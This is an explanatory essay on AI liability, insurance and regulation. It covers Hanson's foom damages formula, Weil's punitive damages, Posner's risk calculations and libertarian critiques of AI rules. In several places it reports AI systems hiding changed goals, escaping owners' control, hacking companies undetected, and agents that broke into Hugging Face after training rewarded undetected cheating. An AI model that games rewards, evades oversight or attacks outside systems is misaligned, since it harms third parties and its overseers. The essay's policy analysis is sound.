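The economist Robin Hanson proposes charging heavily for small disasters, while there is still someone to sue and someone who can pay. In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers "foom," a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, hides its changed goals, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, because so many things would have to go wrong together. For example, an AI might try to deceive its owners and fail, or escape but be unable to do much damage. If companies had to pay heavily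 for near misses, the precautions they took would also make the worst case less likely.

Hanson would apply strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were. Courts already apply it to harm from dynamite and pet tigers, while drivers usually have to pay only if they were negligent. Hanson favors strict liability because, he argues, nobody yet knows what adequate care would look like for an AI of this kind. His rule would be stricter than much of today's product law. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has recommended weighing a product design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence.

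Hanson would set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

Hanson would calculate the bill for an AI accident by adding a fixed amount to the harm to the victims, then multiplying the total by a set number greater than 1 for each of eight warning signs that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole other people's property. If the harm is $9 million, the fixed amount is $1 million and the multiplier is 2, the bill is $10 million with none of the signs, $160 million with four and $2.56 billion with all eight. Because some of these bills would exceed a company's wealth, Hanson would also require liability insurance.

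He presented the scheme as a compromise for people who disagree about the danger, because it would cost little if such accidents never happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said he could see it helping if it applied worldwide. Near misses have already happened. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports that since July 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have hacked companies without their developers noticing.

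Hanson leaves the values of M and F to others, so a legislature could set them low enough to be useless or high enough to end the industry. His scheme also gives companies a reason to hide near misses. It works only if the precautions that prevent clumsy deception also prevent skilful deception, which is uncertain.

The law professor Gabriel Weil reaches a similar proposal from existing law. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that it is too late to sue after the end of the world. Weil agreed, and added that a developer who destroyed the world would die too but would not feel the loss of eight billion other people. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* shows that the problem begins well before extinction, since an AI that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and the damages would exceed any plausible insurance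 policy.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI causes a harm that its maker can pay for, the court would also charge the maker for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. For Ball's company, lawsuits after the $5 trillion attack would leave $42 billion of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a much smaller accident. If the court adds $420 billion to the compensation for that accident, the company's expected cost rises by $42 billion. With the $8 billion it already expected to lose, the total is the full $50 billion, so the company now has reason to buy the precaution.

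The method stops working when the smaller accident is too unlikely. If it were no more likely than the attack, the punitive award would have to be $4.2 trillion, which the company could not pay. With these figures, the smaller accident must have at least about a 5 per cent chance of happening for the company to be able to pay the award. The court must also work out how much danger remained after the company's precautions. Otherwise a company that had removed the risk of catastrophe would pay as much for a small accident as one that had ignored it.

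American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that state courts could drop this requirement for uninsurable risks without waiting for a new statute. It concedes that estimating a catastrophe that never happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge," but argues that liability is not the only approach that faces it. A regulator deciding whether to license the same model would need a similar estimate. But a regulator can make one estimate for the whole country, while courts in each of the fifty states may reach a different one.

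Some supporters of light regulation worry about leaving AI liability to the states. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who favoured a federal moratorium because he thought differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risk consistently or fairly.

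### Apocalypse insurance

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Soares argues that ordinary liability insurance against the end of the world would be cheap and pointless, because the insurer knows that it will never have to pay. He therefore wants anyone who risks other people's lives to pay those people before taking the risk, in return for their permission. He compares this to flying aircraft over houses. A strict libertarian could charge airlines a tiny sum for the chance of a crash, giving them a reason to build safer planes.

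This is close to the arrangement Nozick thought might be fairest, in which a person may act dangerously if he pays everyone he endangers. It would also solve the judgment-proof problem in Ball's example, because a company that had to pay $50 billion in advance for a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage would choose the $20 billion precaution. If the company paid the $50 billion instead, and the money went equally to everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $6.

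Soares thinks a company that takes the profits of a gamble and leaves others with the losses is committing "theft with extra steps." He would prefer people to enforce payment privately, by refusing to trade with anyone who didn't pay. But he doubts the world can organise such a system, so he supports a global halt to advanced AI development, enforced by states, as a last resort.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate what AI companies would owe for the risk of an AI apocalypse. He used a 0.38 per cent chance of one before 2100, an estimate from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) rather than his own. He valued the world at 20 times its annual output, while noting that this ignored the value of human life. If annual output is roughly $100 trillion, the world is worth $2,000 trillion and the expected loss is $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 years, that is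 about $100 billion a year for all AI companies combined.

Alexander found the method almost too powerful. Anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and he wasn't sure whether that was fair or absurd. He also worried that a company could offer promises instead of money. If OpenAI had planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe's resources and leave humanity 90 per cent, it could promise humanity 91 per cent instead. The extra 1 per cent would be worth far more than $100 billion, but everyone would be in as much danger as before. If the scheme rejected such promises, it might price out an invention with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of making it a utopia.

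The result also depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody agrees on. Soares cited a figure that 93 per cent of people working on the problem saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy a large part of the future's value. At 10 per cent, Alexander's method gives about $2.6 trillion a year, 26 times his own estimate. Car insurers can settle such disagreements using crash records, but no comparable records exist for apocalypses. As one commenter pointed out, if probabilities describe people's uncertainty, they will differ from person to person, and no single probability is the correct basis for deciding what to charge.

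People also differ in how much they would charge to accept a risk of death. The same commenter would have accepted a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but said he would refuse any sum if he had $50 million. If everyone at risk had to consent, one person who refused any sum could stop the project. Otherwise, somebody would have to set a price on their behalf.

For a libertarian, this is the most serious difficulty. Another commenter objected that the scheme punishes people for harm they are only predicted to cause, which gives lawmakers wide discretion they could use against any unpopular activity. Milton Friedman had the same worry about neighbourhood effects. A third commenter asked why whoever jailed researchers for refusing to pay would not be "a state by other name." In practice, Soares's premium would work much like a tax on risk, and an official who could set it high enough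 could use it to ban an activity.

Soares agreed with Alexander that his own proposal was underspecified. He said his purpose was to show that risking other people's property and lives without being able to pay for the damage is an indirect form of theft. The objections to his pricing don't refute that point, so it still gives libertarians a reason to object to what the companies are doing, even without a way to calculate what the companies owe.

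### Lawsuits as an alternative to AI laws in 2026

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance. According to Toyo Keizai, liability had support from unlikely allies, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser; and Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

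The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* summarises a September editorial in which *The Washington Post* argued for relying on lawsuits. The *Post* argued that AI models are products and that the law already deters companies from making dangerous ones. It said that treating AI as a problem for all humanity invites the public to share responsibility for the companies' mistakes. It wanted ruinous damages to "make AI companies fear the consequences of behaving recklessly in the present."

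Ezra Klein replied in *The New York Times* that punishing the people responsible would not help once an AI was out of control. He wanted a ban on AI models writing their own code because he feared they would soon build more capable successors without human supervision. His argument did not depend on human extinction, since he also mentioned an AI that raids the world's banks or attacks the power grid. There would still be courts and plaintiffs after such a disaster, but perhaps no company able to pay the damages.

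The *Post*'s argument is strong for the cases already in court, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to compensate a bereaved family, but weak for the disasters Klein described, because "ruinous" damages have no further effect once the company is ruined. *Product liability*, an editorial republished by DT Next, was more cautious. It called liability "an incomplete answer" with the advantage that the laws already exist, and observed that lawsuits had forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business. However, those industries harmed people over many years and survived long enough to learn from the lawsuits they lost.

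Some defenders of free speech and free markets distrust lawsuits too. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that courts regulate when they impose liability, because they use government power. The group expects developers facing broad liability to withhold useful information about medicine or household repairs. It cites the case of two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. They sued the publisher and lost because the court feared that such suits would discourage authors. Ball, too, despises judges and juries second-guessing software design. Damages large enough to deter a catastrophe would frighten developers far more than a claim like the one over the mushroom guide.

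People at risk might instead ask a court to stop a dangerous project before it hurts anyone. Kang (2026) reported in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* that lawyers were doubtful about this approach. A court order would avoid the problem of payment, but a judge would have to decide, as a regulator does, whether a technology was safe enough to use, and would have only the evidence that the two sides chose to present.

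## Trial and error, precaution and the weighing of unlikely disasters

Judges and regulators who decide whether a dangerous project may go ahead must also decide how much evidence of safety to demand. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments had come to demand far too much. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people find out what is safe by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. A law that blocks risky trials therefore also keeps people from learning how to make later trials safer.

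### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky had made the core of this argument nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. By "trial without error" he meant a rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He thought the steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out how they fail, so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered. Proving that something will never cause harm is also extremely expensive, because its developer has to rule out one imaginable danger after another.

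He distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means foreseeing a harm and preventing it, while resilience means being able to recover from a harm and learn from it. A town that builds a flood wall has anticipated floods. If it instead saves the money and trains more doctors and builders, it can respond to a flood, a fire or an epidemic, though some people may die first. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more wealth and general knowledge.

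Wildavsky thought economic growth was itself a safety measure. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he claimed that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in American wealth came with fewer deaths from accidents and disease. According to the Econlib article, infant mortality in the United States fell from 140 deaths per 1,000 births in 1900 to 7 in 2002. The article also cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If so, a safety rule that reduces incomes enough could cause more deaths than it prevents.

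Bans can also push people towards riskier alternatives. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives the example of airline precautions that raise ticket prices and so lead more people to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

Martin Katzman, reviewing the book in the *Cato Journal*, agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that a little more wealth always helps a country that is already rich. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, objected that some of the improvement came from anticipation, since governments monitored public health and found unnoticed hazards. He also complained that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffered from other people's errors. Rights-based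 libertarians should take that objection seriously, because the person who dies in a trial may never have agreed to take part.

Wildavsky did not trust the courts to strike a better balance. As Short reports, he thought strict liability, which Hanson wants for AI accidents, had made injury law resemble regulation, because firms that feared lawsuits kept useful products off the market. Katzman found this surprising, because a court that makes an injurer pay spreads the loss from an accident, which helps people recover.

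### Errors that nobody recovers from

Wildavsky's argument depends on people surviving their errors and learning from them. Suppose a firm runs 100 trials of a new machine, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown. It should expect about one breakdown, and it will know more after repairing the machine. Now suppose each trial has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Any survivors would have a perfect safety record and might wrongly conclude that the trials had been safe.

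The same assumption underlies what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. When a restaurant fails, its customers eat elsewhere and other owners learn from its mistakes. This works because the damage stays within one part of the system, whereas a virus that escapes from one laboratory can infect people in every country. Short pointed out that even backup systems protect people only if they fail independently. Two emergency pumps are little better than one if both run off the same power line.

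Wildavsky knew there were exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. In his 1979 letter, he accepted guarding against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and relying on resilience for the rest. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy supply, since variety protects a country when one source fails.

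But by 1988, as Short describes the book, Wildavsky applied a different test and preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. If a new technology might cause irreversible harm in ways that nobody can predict, the severity of the harm favours anticipation, but the lack of knowledge favours resilience. People who worry about catastrophic technology mostly have this kind of case in mind, and Wildavsky's general argument doesn't settle it.

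Wildavsky's followers sometimes overlook that he was less confident of recovery from some errors than from others. AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, used his *Searching for Safety* to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed (AEI 2024). It argued that the bill was based on the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. Wildavsky's work supports that doubt about committees, but the bill was aimed at disasters such as mass deaths, where he was least confident of recovery.

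### Rules for acting under uncertainty

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under San Francisco's version, adopted in 2003 and quoted in the Econlib article, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly modest, since it allows the city to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require it to ban everything that might be harmful. A much stronger version would forbid an activity until its promoters had proved it safe, a test that Wildavsky's example, the steam engine, would fail.

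The strong version of the precautionary principle has a logical problem as well as a practical one. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI regulation for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel follows the law professor Cass Sunstein in arguing that it gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. Broughel's example is golden rice, which was engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, and he believes the delay caused countless deaths. A regulator who had to avoid every serious risk could neither approve the rice nor delay it, since either choice might do serious harm.

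The philosopher Max More proposed the Proactionary Principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. It values people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. More asked decision-makers to judge risks by the available science rather than by public fear, to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and to keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm. His rule corrects a bias, because people notice someone made ill by a new crop more easily than they notice children who go blind for lack of golden rice. However, it offers little help when scientists can't estimate how likely a disaster is.

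Sunstein kept a narrower form of precaution for that situation. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defended an "anti-catastrophe principle" for dangers that could be catastrophic and whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators may choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as they also consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. If a ban on some research might leave people defenceless against a plague, for example, both options have a catastrophic worst case and the principle no longer clearly favours the ban.

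### Posner and the particle accelerator

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leader of the law-and-economics school, tried to use probabilities even for the worst disasters. That school uses economics to evaluate legal rules and generally favours markets, yet in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) Posner argued that governments should do much more about extreme dangers. He concentrated on asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson's *The Big One* (2007) reports that Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought it would take decades of scientific advance to make them a real threat.

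His most striking example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had considered whether a collision could create a "strangelet," a particle of exotic matter that would convert the matter around it into more of the same. In the worst case, this would shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. It could happen only if several things that physicists consider highly unlikely were all true.

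Posner treated the collider like any other investment. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about a later accelerator, gives his figures. He put the benefits of the experiments at $2.1 billion and their costs at $1.7 billion, a gain of $400 million if no disaster occurred. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster in each of ten years, or about 1 in a million over the decade. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, which gives future losses less weight than immediate ones. One millionth of $500 trillion is $500 million, which turns the $400 million gain into an expected loss of $100 million.

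The answer changes sharply if the probability is ten times smaller or larger:

| Chance of disaster each year | Chance over ten years | Expected cost of disaster | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | $50 million | +$350 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | 1 in 1 million | $500 million | –$100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $5 billion | –$4.6 billion |

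With Posner's other figures, the experiments break even if the chance of disaster is about 1 in 12.5 million a year. Nobody could estimate the danger that precisely. Two teams of physicists had tried to set upper limits on it, based on the fact that the Moon has survived cosmic rays since it formed. Parson reports that the team at the European laboratory CERN put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team's main figure was 1 in 500,000, but its estimates ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. In Posner's calculation, the expected cost of disaster would be $100 billion at the higher probability and $10,000 at the lower.

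The value Posner placed on extinction is just as doubtful. His figure of $600 trillion comes to $100,000 for each of roughly 6 billion people. Yet Reason reports that in a talk about the book he counted $7 million for each life in a plague that killed 100 million Americans. He added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, which brought the cost of the plague to $1 quadrillion, more than his figure for the death of everyone on Earth. At $7 million a life, extinction would cost 70 times as much as he assumed, and the collider would fail his test even if the probability of disaster were ten times lower.

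The lower figure has a partial defence. Posner observed that most people would demand a fortune to play Russian roulette but nothing to accept a minuscule risk, so the value of a life calculated from people's choices depends on the size of the risk. But he attributed the low demand to people's difficulty in grasping tiny probabilities, which is a poor reason to value their lives less. Parson concluded that Posner had developed his method thinly and applied it unevenly, though he was persuaded that all four dangers should be taken more seriously.

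### Can experts say the risk is zero?

Physicists objected more to the probability Posner assigned to the disaster than to the price he put on it. When a writer for Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, asked the university's experimental particle physicists whether his calculation was right, they all said no. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that comparing risks with benefits is useful only if the risk is greater than zero.

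*The Black Hole Case* replies that even a careful expert might be mistaken. It draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of disaster is

P = p(1 – e) + qe

Here p is the chance of disaster if the expert is right, e is the chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and q is the chance of disaster if it is flawed. Suppose the expert calculates that p is 1 in a billion. The article cites a finding that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 life-science papers, so let e be 0.000063. If q is 1 in 1,000, the total chance of disaster is about 1 in 16 million, about 60 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

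The history of accelerator safety gives some reason to take this seriously. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator planned for the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that CERN's Large Hadron Collider could make one if space has extra dimensions. Physicists next argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory questioned that in 2004, and CERN later stopped relying on that argument. In 2008 physicists offered a new argument, based on the survival of certain dense stars.

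But the result depends heavily on q. If q is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error adds almost nothing to the estimated risk. For example, a kettle would be very unlikely to destroy the world even if its safety study were flawed. *The Black Hole Case* accepts that unlimited scepticism would allow opponents to stop any experiment, and recommends looking for specific warning signs, such as a very new theory or scientists whose careers depend on the answer.

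The colliders' safe record is reassuring, but perhaps less so than such records usually are. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that the damage from a strangelet disaster could become visible only some time after the collision that caused it. Further collisions would then take place before anyone knew the results of the earlier ones.

Posner wanted a federal board to review research in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that the government would forbid any project the board found to pose an undue risk to human survival. He also proposed ending subsidies for such experiments unless they had clear benefits, which a libertarian could accept more easily. The Mises Institute replied that the government owned the collider at Brookhaven, and ridiculed the idea of putting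 a dollar value on human extinction. Ending the subsidy would deal with that collider, but not with a dangerous experiment that a private company could afford.

### Pascal's mugging

There is a more general objection to Posner's method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mugger without a weapon who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But if he judges only by probability multiplied by value, the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look sensible. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging," and in public policy the survival of humanity takes the place of the mugger's reward.

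If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, a 1 in a billion chance of it justifies spending $600,000 to prevent it. Counting the trillions of people who might live in the future can justify spending almost anything. The same kind of calculation can also support opposite policies. *The Black Hole Case* notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out." Someone who gives Hawking's claim a 1 in a million chance of being true has about as strong a reason to run the collider as Posner has for stopping a similar one.

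Broughel says governments should set aside the simple cost-benefit calculation in these cases to avoid being bankrupted by phantom risks. He would ask advocates of a restriction to show empirically that the problem exists and to prove that their solution would work. He thinks most cases of Pascal's mugging would fail these tests, and accepts that a danger that passes them may deserve a lot of money. This is a good answer to the mugger, who has no evidence, but it is less convincing when the evidence is incomplete. Nobody can point to an earlier extinction to show that a technology causes extinction, so the proof would have to come from smaller accidents, experiments or theory. Broughel wrote in 2023 that there would presumably be early signs of trouble before an AI apocalypse.

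Broughel also argues that resilience should be the default. His table covers eight possible situations for an AI as capable as people across most tasks. Resilience is the better strategy in four of them, and prevention is never clearly better. But in those four, such an AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy could achieve the desired result. The table therefore shows only that prevention is a mistake when it is useless or unnecessary. Where a danger to everyone's survival is real and easy to prevent, Broughel still leaves the choice open because a ban might hold back careful companies and give malicious groups the advantage. That is a reason to check what a particular ban would do, but it doesn't explain how a policy of resilience would let anyone recover from extinction.

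The charge of Pascal's mugging also applies only to very small probabilities. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is not asking others to act on a remote possibility, so critics have to dispute the estimate.

### Disputes over the probability of doom

People in the AI debate call such a number "p(doom)," meaning the speaker's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause a disaster such as human extinction. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who have spent years criticising apocalyptic claims by environmentalists argue that these estimates make guesswork look precise. They want people to examine the steps by which a disaster would happen.

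Their main example is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. It considered extinction through climate change plausible because an AI might secretly make huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

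The essay also questions whether recent incidents support fears of an AI acting on its own wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The essay explains that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had then given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards off. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because the agents went outside the test and attacked a real company, and the intrusion was the same whether or not they wanted anything.

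Asking for the steps is useful and would have exposed the weakness in RAND's comparison, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. The essay itself calls some dangers plausible and others far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of probability. Someone deciding whether to spend $1 million or $1 billion on a danger needs a better estimate of its size.

### What would be enough evidence to act

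Broughel thinks it would be reasonable to limit by law who could use AI software that was likely to give people easy access to methods of making dangerous pathogens. More generally, he accepts strict precautions when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He would be more willing to accept a licensing scheme that expired unless there was strong evidence of its success.

Wildavsky's 1988 test would require a good prediction of how people would misuse the software, and a remedy known to work. More would ask for scientific evidence of the danger and weigh it against the cures researchers might find with the same software. The *Breakthrough Journal* authors count AI-aided bioweapons among the more familiar dangers, but would want to see how a user could turn the software's answers into a working weapon.

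Posner would need only a rough probability. If the software raised the annual chance of his $1 quadrillion plague by 1 in a million, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and he would restrict the software if its benefits were worth less than that. Sunstein's principle could justify a restriction even if nobody could estimate the probability, provided that the worst case was credible and the restriction was not too costly or dangerous.

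Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without waiting for an attack. They might ask two groups of volunteers to attempt harmless versions of the laboratory steps and give only one group the software. If that group did far better, Broughel would have much of the empirical evidence he asks for. If the results were unclear, the software would stay available under More's burden of proof, but Sunstein could still justify restricting it.

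## The argument that government makes catastrophe more likely

Sunstein and Posner each proposed a rule for deciding when a government should restrict a dangerous technology. Both rules work only if restrictions make people safer, and many libertarians expect restrictions to make people less safe. They argue that officials know too little to write good regulations, that companies will shape regulations to their own advantage, and that governments keep the powers they take in emergencies. Their most serious objection is that a state strong enough to stop every dangerous project could become a permanent tyranny.

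Critics who claim that regulation makes a catastrophe more likely must show that it removes a protection people would otherwise have had or creates a new danger. It isn't enough to show that regulators are ignorant or corrupt. That is a reason to expect little from regulation, but such regulators may only waste money.

### What officials can't know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained the knowledge problem with the price of tin. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else, though few of them know why it became scarce. A planner rationing tin as sensibly would have to learn how much each manufacturer could do without. Much of that knowledge concerns particular machines, customers and places, and nobody writes it down.

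Adam Thierer applies the argument to AI "alignment," the attempt to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values, in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026). Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He thinks people who want the government to ensure alignment are repeating the mistake of the planners Hayek opposed, who treated society as a mathematical problem for experts to solve. He asks whose values the government would choose, and by what authority. He criticises measures including a worldwide pause, government "kill switches," the nationalisation of leading companies and more than 1,800 AI bills in the American states.

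Thierer is right that no official can calculate which values an AI should serve, but alignment also includes the narrower engineering problem of whether a company can stop its own AI from deceiving it or attacking outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could tell that something had gone wrong without a theory of human values.

The market doesn't supply the missing knowledge in this case either. The price of tin works as a signal because whoever uses the tin pays for it. The price of an AI model or a virus experiment leaves out the expected harm to strangers, so it gives buyers and sellers no reason to reduce the risk. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices don't reflect the smoke and noise of factories, and that a ban on certain poisonous substances is compatible with a competitive economy. A follower of Hayek can therefore oppose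 a regulator who directs an industry without opposing every safety rule.

The knowledge problem is most serious when a rule must be detailed. The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a story about Alice, who works on safety at an AI company. A regulator won't approve the company's new model because it is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She is worried about the model's unexplored abilities, but the law was written before the discovery that prompted her concern, and her manager threatens to fire her unless she works only on the approval.

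Alice's story shows how a safety law could make a disaster more likely, by diverting the people who might have found the danger. The essay compares this to the committees that approve research on human subjects. Because the story is invented, it can't show how often this would happen. A company without a regulator might also tell Alice to work on something more profitable.

Officials would need to know less to enforce a simpler rule. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to count chips, but they wouldn't have to understand the model. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and might choose badly. The ban would also require more force than a labelling rule, since the government would have to find and stop everyone who ignored it. So the only way for a government to need less knowledge is often to take more power,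 which is what libertarians fear most.

Thierer accepts some restrictions. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he has long argued for "permissionless innovation," which allows experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and uses narrower laws to deal with particular abuses. So his disagreement with supporters of regulation is partly about whether AI already poses such a threat. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, credits Thierer with recommending Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, which leaves the future open to experiment and competition, with stasis, which tries to control it. Toner takes the dangers of AI seriously but finds this contrast a better basis for criticising some safety proposals than the usual arguments.

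### Bootleggers and Baptists

Even a regulator who knew enough might come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public, a problem called regulatory capture. A company may gain or lose billions from one agency's decision, while most voters never hear of it, so the company tries harder to influence the result. Officials also depend on the industry for technical information, and some hope to work there later.

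In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such laws often have sincere supporters too. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and their moral objection gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers support it because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed, and they never have to meet the Baptists to benefit.

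The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World." In his account, the Baptists are people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He warned that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

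Commentators made the same charge in autumn 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) compared him to the showman P. T. Barnum and argued that he wanted regulation because he could shape it better than any upstart competitor. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* said AI executives had some legitimate concern as well as financial motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they benefited if their products sounded all-powerful. A slowdown would also suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough.

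Yandle's theory is more useful for predicting which rules the industry will support than for judging anyone's sincerity. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of its revenue on that, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might gladly pay if the licence kept the start-up out of the market. Even a pause could help the leading companies if they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to build better ones.

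*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes two stories in which regulation favours established companies. In one, officials approve large computing projects by defence contractors and famous AI companies but turn down a small group that wants to study how models work inside, because the forms suit applicants the government already knows. In the other, a licensing law makes every useful open-source model illegal. Everyone then has to buy from a few large companies, which grow until they supply people's food and housing and give orders to the government.

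None of this shows that the danger is imaginary, just as the bootleggers' profits don't prove the Baptists wrong about drink. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so anyone who judges arguments by their authors' interests has to discount his too. A captured regulator that approves everything leaves people facing roughly the same risk as no regulator, unless they become careless because they think they are protected.

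Matthew Petti made a stronger argument in Reason in September 2026 that capture could increase the danger. He thinks a ban on uncontrolled AI research would leave the technology with an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of both its understanding of AI and the tools it needs to defend itself. This is plausible for computer security, where outsiders often find flaws that a company missed. It is less convincing for a dangerous virus, because someone could misuse published instructions long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

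### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew mainly through wars and depressions. In a crisis, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. Afterwards it gives up some of them, but it remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. People also grow used to the new powers, so they resist less in the next crisis. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

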